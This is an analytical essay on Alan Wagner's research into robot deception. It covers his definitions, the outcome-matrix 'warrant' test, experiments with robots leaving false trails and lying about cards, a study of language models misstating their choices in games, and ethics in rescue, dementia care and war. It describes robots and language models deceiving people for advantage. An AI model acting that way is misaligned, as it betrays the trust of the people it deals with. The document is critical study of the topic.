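# Alan R. Wagner on the ethics of machine deception

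## Who is Alan Wagner, and what does he mean by deception?

Alan R. Wagner is a roboticist at Penn State who studies trust and deception between people and robots. He and Ronald Arkin, his doctoral supervisor at Georgia Tech, wrote some of the first research on robots that decide when to mislead someone. Their standard example was a military robot that hides from enemy soldiers and leaves a false trail. Wagner has since written about robots that lie in conversation and, with larger teams, about what the public thinks such robots should do.

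The work is partly engineering and partly ethics, and the vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. When Wagner and Arkin (2009) write of situations "justifying" deception, they mean that a robot would do better for itself by deceiving, not that deceiving would be right. Wagner's use of "deception" also differs from most people's, since it requires no intention and excludes kind lies.

### Career and writings

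Wagner's curriculum vitae (2016) lists a psychology degree from Northwestern University, a master's in computer science from Boston University and a 2009 doctorate from Georgia Tech, with a thesis on trust and relationships between people and robots. From 2010 he worked at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, rising from postdoctoral fellow to senior research scientist. He is now an associate professor in Penn State's aerospace engineering department, according to the university's *Faculty & Staff Directory*, and is also a senior research associate in Penn State's Rock Ethics Institute.

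*Time* magazine ranked the deception research thirteenth among the inventions of 2010, according to the Rock Ethics Institute's profile page, *Alan R. Wagner*. A Georgia Tech press release from that year, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, presents the work as probably the first detailed study of the subject. The word "detailed" matters, because Dario Floreano and colleagues had already reported robots that evolved deceptive signals in 2007. When selection favoured individual robots over whole colonies, and the robots were genetically dissimilar, some came to signal that they were near food when they were not. Wagner and Arkin cite that result, and their own work added a robot that works out, case by case, whether to deceive.

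Most of the theory is in four texts, only one of which Wagner wrote alone. The first, a 2009 conference paper partly funded by the Office of Naval Research, came out while he was still a doctoral candidate. In it, Wagner and Arkin asked when a robot should deceive. They warned that people may judge a robot that deceives too often to be unreliable or malicious, but that a robot that cannot deceive at all may fare badly in a conflict. They proposed an algorithm for identifying the situations in which a robot should deceive, and left the ethics for a longer article.

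That article appeared in 2011. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin turned from when to deceive to how to do it. They argued that a deceiver needs specific knowledge of the *mark*, the person or machine it is trying to deceive, and that this knowledge limits how well the deception can work.

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* followed in 2012. Wagner lists himself as the third of its three authors, after Arkin and Patrick Ulam, so its positions are not his alone. Deception is the last of the five subjects in its subtitle, after enforcement, moral emotions, dignity and trust. The paper includes the examples of the panicking rescue victim and the Alzheimer's patient, and a call for professional societies to discuss rules.

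The one text Wagner wrote alone is *Lies and Deception*, a chapter in the 2014 collection *Robots that Talk and Listen*. He asked whether a framework built for false trails and hiding places could also cover speech, including white lies and polite lies, and whether a robot could use its past dealings with people to decide whether to lie. A workshop paper on robots that exaggerate followed a year later.

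In the 2020s the research question changed from what a robot can do to what people think it should do. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues studied how and why people judge that a robot should or should not deceive. Wagner is the third of its seven authors. In *What Should a Robot Do?* (2024), Rogers, Webber and colleagues presented scenarios about a child or an older adult to 82 people and to six large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Wagner is the last of its eight authors, who include Arkin. The National Science Foundation supported this work through a project on competing ethical frameworks for robots, which Penn State's page *Alan Wagner* lists at $900,000 over three years.

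### Two borrowed definitions

Wagner takes his definition of deception from C. F. Bond and M. Robinson, who wrote about its evolution in 1988 and called it "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin also considered several other definitions. One author defined deception as deliberate action for a specific purpose, and another tied it to the intent to manipulate. The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel described it as choosing actions to manipulate someone's beliefs and exploit the resulting mistakes. Wagner and Arkin objected that the economists' definition leaves out the passive, unintended deception that biologists find everywhere in nature.

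Wagner and Arkin break deception into five steps, which they illustrate with a grasshopper coloured like rock and moss. The deceiver selects a false communication (in this case, through the grasshopper's biology) and transmits it. The mark receives it, interprets it, and acts differently as a result. Here, the predator sees rock, concludes that there is no grasshopper, and does not attack. The grasshopper has no intention to deceive. Its camouflage also depends on how the predator sees, and colour would not hide it from a robot that relied on infrared. This is one reason Wagner and Arkin insist that the deceiver know the mark.

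The definition's breadth is useful in robotics because researchers can call a machine's behaviour deceptive without first settling whether the machine has intentions. Floreano's food-signalling robots, for example, clearly qualify. The breadth is less useful in ethics, because people usually care a great deal whether someone meant to mislead them.

Wagner, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Carson, defines a lie as a false statement by someone who knows that it is false. This is narrower than his definition of deception because it requires words and a speaker who knows they are false, but it is also wider because it does not depend on who benefits.

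The definitions of deception and lying overlap only in part. Camouflage, mimicry and distraction are deceptions but not lies, because no one states anything. A white lie is not deceptive on Wagner's account, because it does nothing for the liar. A bluff is both a lie and a deception, because the bluffer knowingly says something false and stands to gain by it. Wagner reserves the term *deceptive lie* for cases that are both.

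Wagner's sorting is not quite consistent, because he also puts half-truths in the overlap between lying and deception. His example is a thief who is accused of taking one item and truthfully denies it, while hiding the theft of another. This is surely deception, but everything the thief says is true, so it cannot be a lie by Carson's definition.

The terms also changed. Rogers and colleagues adopt the Ettinger and Jehiel definition that Wagner and Arkin had passed over in 2009, and they use "deception" and "lying" interchangeably. In one of their scenarios, a robot plays a game badly on purpose so that a child can win. The robot makes no statement and apparently gains no benefit, so a respondent who approves of this behavior is not approving of "deception" as the earlier papers define it.

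### Who gains and who pays

Wagner classifies lies by their consequences, as the economist Uri Gneezy did in 2005. A *prosocial lie* tends to benefit the listener and disadvantage the liar, while a deceptive lie benefits the liar and disadvantages the listener. His examples of prosocial lies are white lies and "lies-to-children", the simplifications that make an explanation easier to follow. He states flatly that prosocial lies are not deceptive, and at one point writes of "honest lying".

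One argument for this approach is that the form of a lie doesn't show whether it helps or harms the listener. An exaggeration can encourage him or cheat him, and only the results distinguish the two. Gneezy's experiments lend some support, since people who played a deception game for money were sensitive to how their lies would affect the other players. But I would guess that the main attraction for any engineer is practical, because a programmer can write gains and losses as numbers and a robot can compare them. In Wagner's own tests, the robot had no concept of a lie and chose among statements according to the results they would bring.

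The scheme fails to account for people who may object to a falsehood even while gaining from it. It also changes which cases count as deception. Wagner suggests that a rescue robot might be unwise to tell an injured person the honest odds of survival. Under the chapter's definition, a comforting falsehood in that situation is prosocial and so not deception, yet Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote in 2012 that rescue robots may need to deceive.

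### Lies as tables of outcomes

Wagner compares rewards and costs using an *outcome matrix*, a table that lists the actions open to each of two parties. For every pair of actions, it shows each party's reward minus its cost. Zero means the encounter leaves that party no better or worse off. Wagner represents polite lies and white lies in their simplest form, in which only the liar has a choice.

| | Liar tells the truth | Liar lies |
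|---|---|---|
| Polite lie | liar −10, listener −10 | liar +10, listener +10 |
| White lie | liar 0, listener −10 | liar 0, listener +10 |

The numbers are arbitrary, and only the differences between them count. Suppose a host asks a guest about an overcooked dinner. If the truth would spoil the evening for both of them and praise would save it, the guest is in the first row. If the guest is about to leave and has nothing at stake, only the host's feelings depend on the answer, and the same compliment becomes a white lie. (The liar in that row loses nothing by lying, so it fits Wagner's definition of a prosocial lie only loosely.)

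A bluff needs a larger table because the listener can respond. The liar chooses whether to tell the truth or bluff, and the listener chooses whether to challenge what the liar says. A successful bluff benefits the liar and harms the listener, but the liar has to consider that the listener may challenge it.

Game theorists use the same tables to find the best strategy, assuming that the players are rational. Wagner's approach draws more on interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in a 1978 book. In their theory, people first perceive a situation's rewards and costs, then transform them according to temperament before acting. An egoist leaves the values unchanged, an altruist replaces his own outcomes with his partner's, and a cooperative person adds the two together. In the white-lie row, an egoist has no reason to prefer either answer,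 since both give him 0, while an altruist lies because his partner gets +10 from the lie and −10 from the truth. In the polite-lie row, both lie.

Wagner uses two measures to summarise a matrix. *Interdependence* is how far one party's outcome depends on what the other does. In an independent situation, an action might bring someone 9 whatever the partner chooses; in a dependent one, the same action might bring 9 or 2, depending on the partner's choice. *Correspondence* is how far the two parties' outcomes rise and fall together. It is high for teammates and low for opponents, and by conflict Wagner and Arkin mean low correspondence. Polite lies tend to occur where correspondence is high and bluffs where it is low. White lies tend to occur where the liar's outcome does not depend on the partner at all.

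The polite lie is a problem for Wagner and Arkin's 2009 argument that a false communication implies conflict. They reasoned that if the two parties' outcomes corresponded, the truth could be expected to serve them both. In the polite-lie row the outcomes correspond perfectly, yet each party loses ten points if the truth is told. Wagner can reply that a lie with no loser is not a deceptive lie. But Bond and Robinson's definition requires only that the communicator benefit, and the polite liar does. By that definition, some deception takes place without conflict, and Wagner and Arkin's algorithm will miss it because it recommends deception only where interdependence and conflict are both high.

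## When does Wagner's model tell a robot to deceive?

In Wagner and Arkin's test, the robot builds an outcome matrix for its encounter with someone and uses it to calculate interdependence and correspondence. The situation warrants deception if and only if interdependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another.

Wagner and Arkin derive both conditions from Bond and Robinson's definition. The communication is false, which implies conflict, since two parties who want the same thing should both benefit from the truth. The falsehood can benefit the robot only if the robot's outcome depends on what the mark does next, so a robot that loses nothing by being found has no reason to hide.

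### Computing the verdict

The formulas are Kelley and Thibaut's. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, built them into a procedure that a robot can run on an outcome matrix. It splits the variation in the robot's outcomes into three parts: the difference that its own choice makes on average (B), the difference that its partner's choice makes (P), and the difference that depends on the combination of the two (J). Interdependence is the share of the variation that the robot does not control alone:

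interdependence = (P² + J²) / (B² + P² + J²)

It runs from 0, where the partner's choice makes no difference, to 1. Correspondence also needs the partner's three quantities, here in small letters:

correspondence = 2(Bp + Pb + Jj) / (B² + P² + J² + b² + p² + j²)

This is +1 when whatever helps one party helps the other equally, and −1 when every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

In Wagner and Arkin's standard example, attackers are overrunning a military base and a valuable robot must hide in the left, centre or right corridor. A soldier can search only one. If he picks the robot's corridor, he gets +10 and the robot gets −10; otherwise, the numbers swap. In a simplified version with two corridors, neither corridor is better on average for the robot or the soldier, so B and P are zero for both. The payoffs depend only on whether their choices match, so J is 20 for one and −20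 for the other. Interdependence is therefore 1 and correspondence is −1, which makes this the clearest possible case for deception.

Suppose the robot hides on the left. It might leave muddy tracks leading to the centre, so that the soldier expects his +10 there. Honest tracks, leading left, would get the robot captured. The false tracks work only if the soldier can see them, which is why Wagner and Arkin call their two conditions necessary but not sufficient. The robot also needs a false communication that will influence this mark.

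All of this assumes that the robot has the right matrix. Wagner and Arkin rely on an earlier algorithm of Wagner's to build it, in which a robot recognises people by features such as height and hair colour and corrects its estimate of their preferences after each encounter. They note that the algorithm had worked only for partners whose preferences stayed the same. A robot that misjudged someone's preferences could wrongly conclude that their interests conflicted with its own, and deceive them.

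### Choosing the thresholds

The thresholds are constants that a designer sets for each application. In 2011, Wagner and Arkin used 0.49 for interdependence and −0.33 for correspondence, and tried the test on five standard games.

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
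| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends on the payoffs |

They thought these results matched ordinary human behaviour, since teammates rarely deceive each other and poker players do it all the time. But they had not tested this with people, and they called the evidence preliminary and said that experiments with human subjects were still necessary. Wagner and Robinette (2015), in *Towards Robots that Trust*, later ran such experiments on the related question of when a situation calls for trust.

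The interdependence threshold seems to have been chosen to fit the answers. The competitive game scores 0.5, just above the threshold of 0.49. In 2009 the threshold was 0.66, which the same game does not reach, but the published result was also "true".

In the game of chicken, each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Chicken has the same two scores as the trust game, so the test cannot distinguish them. Wagner and Arkin say that deception becomes warranted in chicken if the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. By their formula, with the other payoffs unchanged, the highest payoff has to rise from 12 to about 135 before correspondence falls below −0.33.

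The trust game shows a more serious gap in the test. Both players get 12 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. A player who has already decided not to cooperate can raise his own outcome from 4 to 8, and cut his partner's from 4 to 0, by falsely promising to cooperate. The test still returns "no" because the players' interests mostly agree. So a robot that follows the test will sometimes pass up a gain, and a "no" doesn't prove that a machine has nothing to gain by misleading people.

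The scores also don't depend on the overall size of the stakes. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand changes neither score, so the result is the same for a children's game and a manhunt. Unequal stakes produce odder results. In the two-corridor game, once one side has about six times as much to lose as the other, correspondence rises above −0.33 and deception is no longer warranted. The model would therefore rule out deception for a robot facing destruction simply because the searcher had little to gain.

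### What the early experiments measured

In a 2009 simulation, which they reported again in 2011, Wagner and Arkin measured how much a robot gains by deceiving when the test allows it. They filled 1,000 outcome matrices with random numbers. In the control runs, two simulated agents each chose the action that looked best for itself. In the other runs, one agent applied the test first. Whenever deception was warranted, the deceiver chose from the true matrix and the mark chose from a false one.

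Only 191 of the 1,000 situations warranted deception. Deceiving in those 191 was enough to raise the deceiver's average outcome significantly, even when the mark was fooled only 80 percent of the time. Wagner said in Georgia Tech's press release that most social robots will probably deceive rarely, but robots that recognise the need to deceive will do better than those that do not.

Wagner and Arkin conceded that the result might look trivial, because their definition of deception already includes a benefit. They replied that nobody knew how large the benefit was, or how quickly it would shrink when deception failed. That is fair, but the simulation is weak evidence for the test itself. The control agents never deceived, and there was no comparison with agents that deceived in every situation or in 191 chosen at random, so the results can't show that the thresholds picked out the right situations.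 Deception also carried no penalty, because each encounter happened only once and a mark who saw through the trick could not respond later.

The 2011 hide-and-seek experiments provide even less evidence about *when* to deceive, because hide-and-seek always passes the test. They measured how well a robot could deceive. In simulation, the seeker had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, and the hider could plant a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks. Before hiding, the hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about the seeker's sensors, and the seeker always answered honestly. The hider escaped 78 percent of the time with no questions and 95 percent with all three. A seeker guessing at random would have missed the hider about 67 percent of the time.

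In this set-up, seekers without sensors did about as well as chance. Those with sensors did worse because they treated whatever they sensed as true, which made them easier to fool.

Wagner and Arkin then used two small wheeled robots. The hider set off towards one hiding place, knocked over coloured markers on the way, then changed course. It fooled the seeker in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures were mechanical, with the hider either missing markers it meant to hit or clipping one that gave it away. A seeker searching at random would have failed in about 13 of 20 trials, so 15 is not impressive on its own. A better comparison would be with trials in which the hider left an honest trail, which would presumably have led the seeker straight to it, but Wagner and Arkin ran none.

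### Lying about cards

In his 2014 chapter, Wagner used a simpler method, in which a robot made whichever statement scored best given the game and its own disposition. A small humanoid robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot said whether the guess was right, without having to show the card.

Points depended on what the person was led to believe. In the cooperative version, both players gained 10 points if the robot said the person's guess was correct and lost 10 if it said the guess was wrong. In the competitive version, the robot lost whatever the person gained, and vice versa. Wagner ran each version with an egoistic robot, which maximised its own points, and an altruistic one, which maximised the person's. Each of the four combinations lasted 20 rounds, and a coin toss decided the person's guesses.

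The egoistic robot in the competitive game lied after every correct guess and never after a wrong one. In the other three conditions the robot did the reverse, telling people who had guessed wrongly that they were right. Wagner had predicted these results, which were almost inevitable because the payoffs determined the best statement in every case. The experiment shows that the scheme runs on a physical robot that has to see a card and understand speech.

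The cooperative game also shows how far the chapter had moved from the earlier test. Under the 2011 algorithm, deception would never be warranted in this game, because the players' outcomes correspond perfectly. Yet the robot lied after every wrong guess. The egoistic robot told the same pleasant lies as the altruistic one, because they earned it 10 points too. Wagner accepts that nobody can work out a liar's disposition from behaviour in a cooperative situation, and suggests that a robot trying to understand a person's lies might have to be more confrontational. A person dealing with a robot has the same problem, because its kind lies are no evidence that it will stay kind when its interests change.

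Wagner's most interesting conclusion is that lying doesn't require a concept of a lie, since his robot lied without one. But he overstates a bit when he uses the word "emerge" for how the lying came about, because the game he programmed already included the option of announcing the wrong colour and rewarded it. He acknowledges that it is an open question how a robot would discover this option for itself, and suggests that it might learn by watching someone else lie.

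### The cost of being caught

Wagner notes that most people see some downside to lying, and his next experiment added a penalty for it. The person could now challenge the robot's announcement. The robot lost 20 points if it was caught lying, and the person lost 20 for challenging a true announcement.

The robot played six rounds with each of four people. Those in a green doctor's uniform challenged 20 percent of the time, and those in an orange prisoner's uniform challenged 80 percent of the time. Wagner had assigned the colours arbitrarily, and the robot had to learn what they meant. The people knew the card and always guessed correctly, so the robot always had something to gain from lying.

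| What the robot learned | Lied to likely challengers | Lied to unlikely challengers | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual habits and what uniforms predict | 25% | 92% | −160 |
| Individual habits only | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Nothing (assumed a 50% chance of challenge) | 100% | 100% | −240 |

These percentages come from very few rounds, but the pattern is what one would expect from the design. Learning made the robot more honest with suspicious people and barely changed how it treated the others. Once it had learned what the uniforms predicted, it could also use a stranger's clothes to decide whether to lie to him.

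By Wagner's measure this was an improvement, since the robot scored more points, but ethically it is close to backwards. Only the chance of being caught discouraged the robot from lying, so it lied most to the people least likely to question it. Outside a card game, those would include people who trust the robot and people who can't check what it tells them. People often hesitate to lie because the lie would hurt someone or because they think lying is wrong, and both reasons still apply when the listener is gullible.

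In the warrant test, the mark's interests count only through correspondence. Strangely, a loss for the mark that matches the robot's gain counts *in favour* of deceiving, because it is a sign of conflict.

Wagner could answer that the framework can account for other drawbacks of lying. An altruistic robot already gives full weight to the listener's outcomes, and a programmer could subtract points for every lie. But someone has to decide how altruistic the robot should be, or how many points to subtract, before the outcome matrices can reflect either choice. That decision is the moral question the model was supposed to help with.

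Arkin, Ulam and Wagner come close to admitting this in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. They restate the test, add that deception may sometimes be "morally warranted", and say that its ethical ramifications need further investigation. The algorithm doesn't connect that moral sense of "warranted" with the strategic one. The same paper describes an "ethical governor", a software component that stops a military robot from firing when the laws of war forbid it. The deception algorithm has no equivalent component, so once deception counts as warranted, the next step is to choose the false communication.

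### Language models in similar games

Wagner had to program the option of lying into his robot. Language models can write false statements without having that option added, which makes them a useful comparison, though neither Wagner's chapter nor the study described here makes it. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models play two-player games with payoffs much like Wagner's. Each model chose an action and sent the other player a message, without being told to deceive. The researchers counted how often a message misstated the model's choice. Like Wagner, they used a definition of deception that requires no intention.

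Both of Wagner and Arkin's conditions affected how often the models misstated their choices. Five of the eight models did so significantly more often in a competitive game than in one where every payoff was zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus misstated its choice in 32 of 144 competitive games and in 4 of 144 zero-payoff games. Five models also misstated their choices less often when the other player had already moved, so that the message could no longer affect the result. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo went from 23 cases to none.

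Cooperation made less difference than the warrant test would predict. Only Claude Opus was significantly more honest in stag hunt, a cooperative game with the same structure as Wagner and Arkin's trust game. Taylor and Bergen counted 172 misstatements in that game across all eight models. In 164 of them, the model announced the cooperative choice and then took the safe one, which is the false promise that the warrant test misses.

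The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. The study does not show what went on inside them, and they may have learned strategies for such games from their training data. But it does suggest Wagner was right that a system can misstate the facts when doing so is to its advantage, even if nobody programmed a rule about lying.

Unlike Wagner's robot, the models could also respond to a moral reminder that changed no payoffs. When Taylor and Bergen added "Remember that lying is morally wrong", four of the eight models misstated their choices significantly less often. GPT-4 Turbo stopped altogether. Meta's Llama 3 70b, the most deceptive model, still misstated its choice in 58 cases, down from 71.

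## Can deception be right in rescue, dementia care or war?

Wagner devotes very little of his writing to the moral case for deceptive robots. He and Arkin gave rescue and patient care a few sentences at the end of their 2011 article, and Arkin and colleagues reused most of those sentences in 2012. Neither text states its premises. Yet Arkin and colleagues drew a strong conclusion in 2012, that deception may be "necessary in order for the robot to act morally". If that is right, deceiving someone is sometimes a duty, and a robot that could only tell the truth would sometimes do wrong.

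### Calming a disaster victim

Both articles suggest that a search-and-rescue robot may need to deceive a panicking victim to calm her or win her cooperation. The argument is presumably that someone who panics in a collapsed building may hurt herself or obstruct the rescue, and that a falsehood may calm her when the truth would not. On this argument, the robot should tell her the falsehood because her survival matters more during the rescue than her having accurate information.

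Few people would dispute the premise about survival, but the premise that only a falsehood will work is doubtful, and the articles offer no evidence for it. A robot could also calm people by telling them something true, such as that help has arrived. A false reassurance can backfire, since a woman who believes that the way out is clear may try to use it.

In a different case from Wagner's 2014 chapter, a robot knows that an injured person's chances are poor. He writes that honesty may be unwise here and that dishonesty in such cases is "generally viewed as acceptable and often preferable". He cites no source for this, although elsewhere in the chapter he cites psychologists on white lies and everyday lying. Medical practice has moved away from lying to the sick and dying, which Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) describe in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* as now uncommon.

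Wagner could reply that someone trapped under rubble, unlike a hospital patient, has no treatment to choose, so knowing her odds may not help her. But she might want to leave a message for her children, and she could put it off if the robot told her she would be fine. The robot could also avoid the subject, which would not be a lie by Wagner's definition because the robot would have stated nothing false.

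In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher thinks that the ordinary human rules apply when a robot misleads people about the world, so it may tell such a lie if a person in its place could rightly tell it. This premise would help Wagner. Danaher calls this kind of deception *external state deception* and distinguishes it from two others. In *superficial state deception*, a robot seems to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals a capacity that it has.

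Blocked exits and survival odds are facts about the world, so on Danaher's view a rescue robot may say whatever a good paramedic may say about them, and no more. His view doesn't settle whether the paramedic should lie, but it implies that a lie is no more objectionable because a robot tells it. The public may see it similarly. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports that people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not lies about its own capabilities.

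### Treating a patient who refuses

Wagner and Arkin noted in 2011 that a helpful robot's goals will sometimes, though not usually, conflict with a patient's. Their example was patients with acute trauma, who may need to be misled before they will cooperate. In the 2012 version of the passage, the patients have Alzheimer's disease, and the purpose of misleading them is "proper treatment".

Deceiving a trauma patient differs morally from deceiving a patient with advanced Alzheimer's. The trauma patient may soon be able to make her own decisions, find out what the robot did and resent it, while the Alzheimer's patient may never again be able to follow an honest explanation. In a University of Waterloo text on when caregivers may deceive patients, Abdool lists mental capacity, compliance with treatment and the risk of significant distrust among the constraints on deception. Abdool also asks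 whether any plausible alternative would do more good with less harm.

Suppose a woman with Alzheimer's refuses her heart pills because she is waiting for her husband, who died years ago. A robot tells her that he wants her to take them now. The argument for the lie needs four premises: the pills are good for her, she cannot weigh the real reasons for taking them, the lie will work where gentler methods have failed, and a carer who leaves her untreated fails her. If all four are true, the lie looks like a duty, as the 2012 paper suggests. But any of them can be false. In another case, the pills might be sedatives that mainly suit the staff. The woman might understand the explanation on a better day, or take the pills from a nurse she knows.

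Danaher gives an example of a lie most people admire: someone hiding Jews in the basement lies to Nazi authorities. The example shows that a rule against all lying can lead to terrible results, but it helps less with the heart pills. The Nazi official has no claim to the truth, because he would use it to kill people. The patient, by contrast, is the person the carer wants to protect, and the information concerns her own body and husband.

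In *Robot lies in health care* (2015), Matthias comes close to the 2012 position. He sets four criteria for permissible deception by robots and thinks that deception is sometimes "morally indicated". But he reaches these criteria by analysing autonomy, trust and how deception damages people's trust in what a robot communicates. Arkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without naming any conditions.

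### Good intentions and harmful results

Among the critics, Sharkey and Sharkey make the argument that bears most directly on care. In their survey paper, Cruz, Wagner and colleagues wrongly report them as arguing that deception by a robot is never acceptable. The Sharkeys say explicitly that not all deceptive illusions in robotics are wrong. They accept that some are harmless fun and that Paro, a furry robot seal, can improve the well-being of vulnerable people.

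The Sharkeys don't think good intentions are enough to justify a deception, because they judge it by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever anyone intended. They contrast their view with that of Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who hold that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for his own ends. Sorell and Draper's view resembles Wagner's classification of lies by who benefits.

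The Sharkeys describe care homes that give baby dolls to people with dementia. The dolls can comfort patients and stimulate their memories, but some patients come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it. They also worry that relatives will visit less because a robot seems to meet a patient's need for company. Patients may confide in the robot without realising who else will receive the information, or follow advice that it is not competent to give.

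Much of this is speculative. The Sharkeys admit that the evidence on children is thin, since nobody could ethically leave a child with only robots for company to see what happened, and their points about older people are also mostly conjecture. Because of this uncertainty, they would put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as with a new drug. Robots for sensitive uses, such as the care of vulnerable older people, would be prohibited unless convincing evidence showed that they improved well-being.

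That rule would allow Wagner's Alzheimer's case if someone showed that patients do better with the robot, but the 2012 paper offers no such evidence. One could object that patients would go untreated while manufacturers collect it. This seems a fair objection to a slow approval process, but a weaker one to having to show a benefit at all, since the benefit is the whole justification for the lie.

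The Sharkeys and Danaher disagree most about robots that seem to care. Danaher holds that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings, so people should treat a robot's affection as genuine if its behaviour is consistent and complete enough. The Sharkeys think that a person who believes a robot cares about her is mistaken, and that the robot has deceived her even if nobody intended it. If the woman takes her pills because she thinks the robot is fond of her, the Sharkeys would count that as deception even if everything it told her was true.

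Danaher is stricter than Wagner about what follows once such a bond exists. He argues that companion and care robots can enter the kind of "thick" relationship that people have with friends and family, which carries duties of loyalty. In his view, a robot that then conceals its capacities against the user's interests betrays her. He discusses a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Wagner's chapter describes a hypothetical physical-therapy robot that judges whether a patient is exhausted or pretending. If the robot hid this assessment behind friendly encouragement, it could be betraying the patient in Danaher's sense.

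He also proposes asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes another man's love letters. The question is useful for examining the phrase "proper treatment", because the lie about the husband may serve the patient or a care home that wants everyone medicated on schedule.

### The patient in the outcome matrix

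Wagner's own theory fits these cases badly. His definition requires deception to benefit the deceiver, and a robot gains nothing when a patient takes her heart pills. The lie about her husband is therefore not deception by his definition, and neither is the comforting lie to an injured person.

If completing its task counts as a benefit to the robot, then every falsehood that achieves its purpose benefits the robot, and the definition no longer separates kind lies from selfish ones. Wagner's later work has in effect dropped the requirement that the deceiver benefit. Cruz and colleagues describe their subject as "prosocial deception", which would be a contradiction in the chapter's terms.

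The warrant test recommends deception when interdependence and conflict are both high. Wagner never applies it to a patient, so the numbers here are only illustrative. The robot gets +10 if the woman takes the pill and −10 if she refuses. The problem is that her own outcomes depend on whether the matrix records what she wants now or what is good for her.

| What the matrix records for the patient | She takes the pill | She refuses | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
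|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants now | robot +10, patient −10 | robot −10, patient +10 | −1 | Yes |
| What is good for her | robot +10, patient +10 | robot −10, patient −10 | +1 | No |

Interdependence is 1 in both rows because her choice alone determines the robot's outcome. The verdict therefore depends on how the designer fills in her side of the matrix. Wagner's robots estimate a partner's preferences from past encounters, which suggests that the first row applies.

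In that row the test approves lying to the Alzheimer's patient, but for a bad reason, since the conflict consists entirely of the patient's objection. The test would also approve lying to a mentally competent adult who refuses chemotherapy, because the numbers would be the same. They would also be the same for the target of a robot that Danaher describes, which misleads people about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.

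The test forbids the lie in the second row, because two parties who want the same outcome should both benefit from the truth. That reasoning assumes that the listener can use the truth to pursue her own good. Wagner and Arkin make this assumption, since their mark always picks the action that it believes will be best for itself. Alzheimer's disease is a problem for carers because patients often can't use the truth in this way.

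The case of the injured person under the rubble fails the test for another reason. If nothing she does can affect the rescue, the robot's outcome does not depend on her, so interdependence is zero. Under the test, the robot should then not lie to her, however much the lie would comfort her.

The chapter's altruistic robot would do better because it chooses the statement that is best for the listener. But it would tell a comforting lie whenever the lie scored higher than the truth, as it did in the card game, unless a designer assigned some value to truth itself.

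### Ruses and perfidy in war

War fits the theory best, because an enemy's interests really do conflict with the robot's, but Wagner's texts contain less moral argument about war than about the other cases. Wagner and Arkin say that deception "obviously" has utility in military situations, since people have used it to gain an advantage throughout recorded history. But usefulness doesn't make deception right, since many useful acts in war are crimes.

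Deceiving enemy soldiers is easy to defend morally, since they have no right to know where a robot is hiding. In Wagner and Arkin's example, attackers who found the robot would gain valuable information and hardware, while a false trail would only waste their time. Leaving a false trail is gentler than shooting at them, if that is the alternative. In his solo paper *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin also quotes Sun Tzu and Machiavelli praising military deceit and notes that the US Army has a field manual on the subject. This is evidence that soldiers accept deception, but it doesn't establish which deceptions are right.

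International law is more exact. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means leading him to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, while intending to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it is bound by the Hague Regulations of 1907, which also allow ruses and forbid killing or wounding an enemy treacherously.

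The muddy tracks in Wagner and Arkin's example are a ruse. A commander who had a robot raise a white flag, wait for soldiers to approach and then open fire would be committing perfidy. Painting a red cross on the robot to protect it from attack would also be illegal, even if the robot never fired, because the Protocol separately bans improper use of the emblem.

The ethics passages in the 2011 and 2012 articles mention neither ruses nor perfidy, and the warrant test cannot distinguish them, because the stakes for robot and soldier may be the same in both cases. The method's next step could make perfidy more likely, because the robot looks for a false signal that will influence this particular mark, and a soldier who respects the law will respond very reliably to a white flag or a red cross. A designer would have to keep such signals off the robot's list.

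The "ethical governor" in the 2012 paper does not fill this gap, because it checks only lethal actions, and sending a false signal is not a lethal action. Designers could presumably add a rule against firing on anyone who approached because of a protected sign, but the governor would then need a record of the robot's earlier signals.

The governor also shows why the ban matters. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor holds fire and alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner. An enemy could exploit this by faking surrender, and armies that faced this trick often enough would have a reason to switch the rule off.

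Perfidy also requires an intention to betray, which Wagner's definition of deception deliberately leaves out. If a robot has no intentions of its own, a court would have to look for that intention in the people who designed or deployed it. The Sharkeys similarly object that the 2012 paper describes robots as deceptive when the programmer was responsible. They go too far in saying that the behaviour was explicitly hand-coded. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiding robot made ten trips to each hiding place to learn which markers it tended to knock over, then used the results to choose a misleading pattern. But people gave the robot its goal and method, so the Sharkeys are right that the responsibility was human.

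### The call for guidelines

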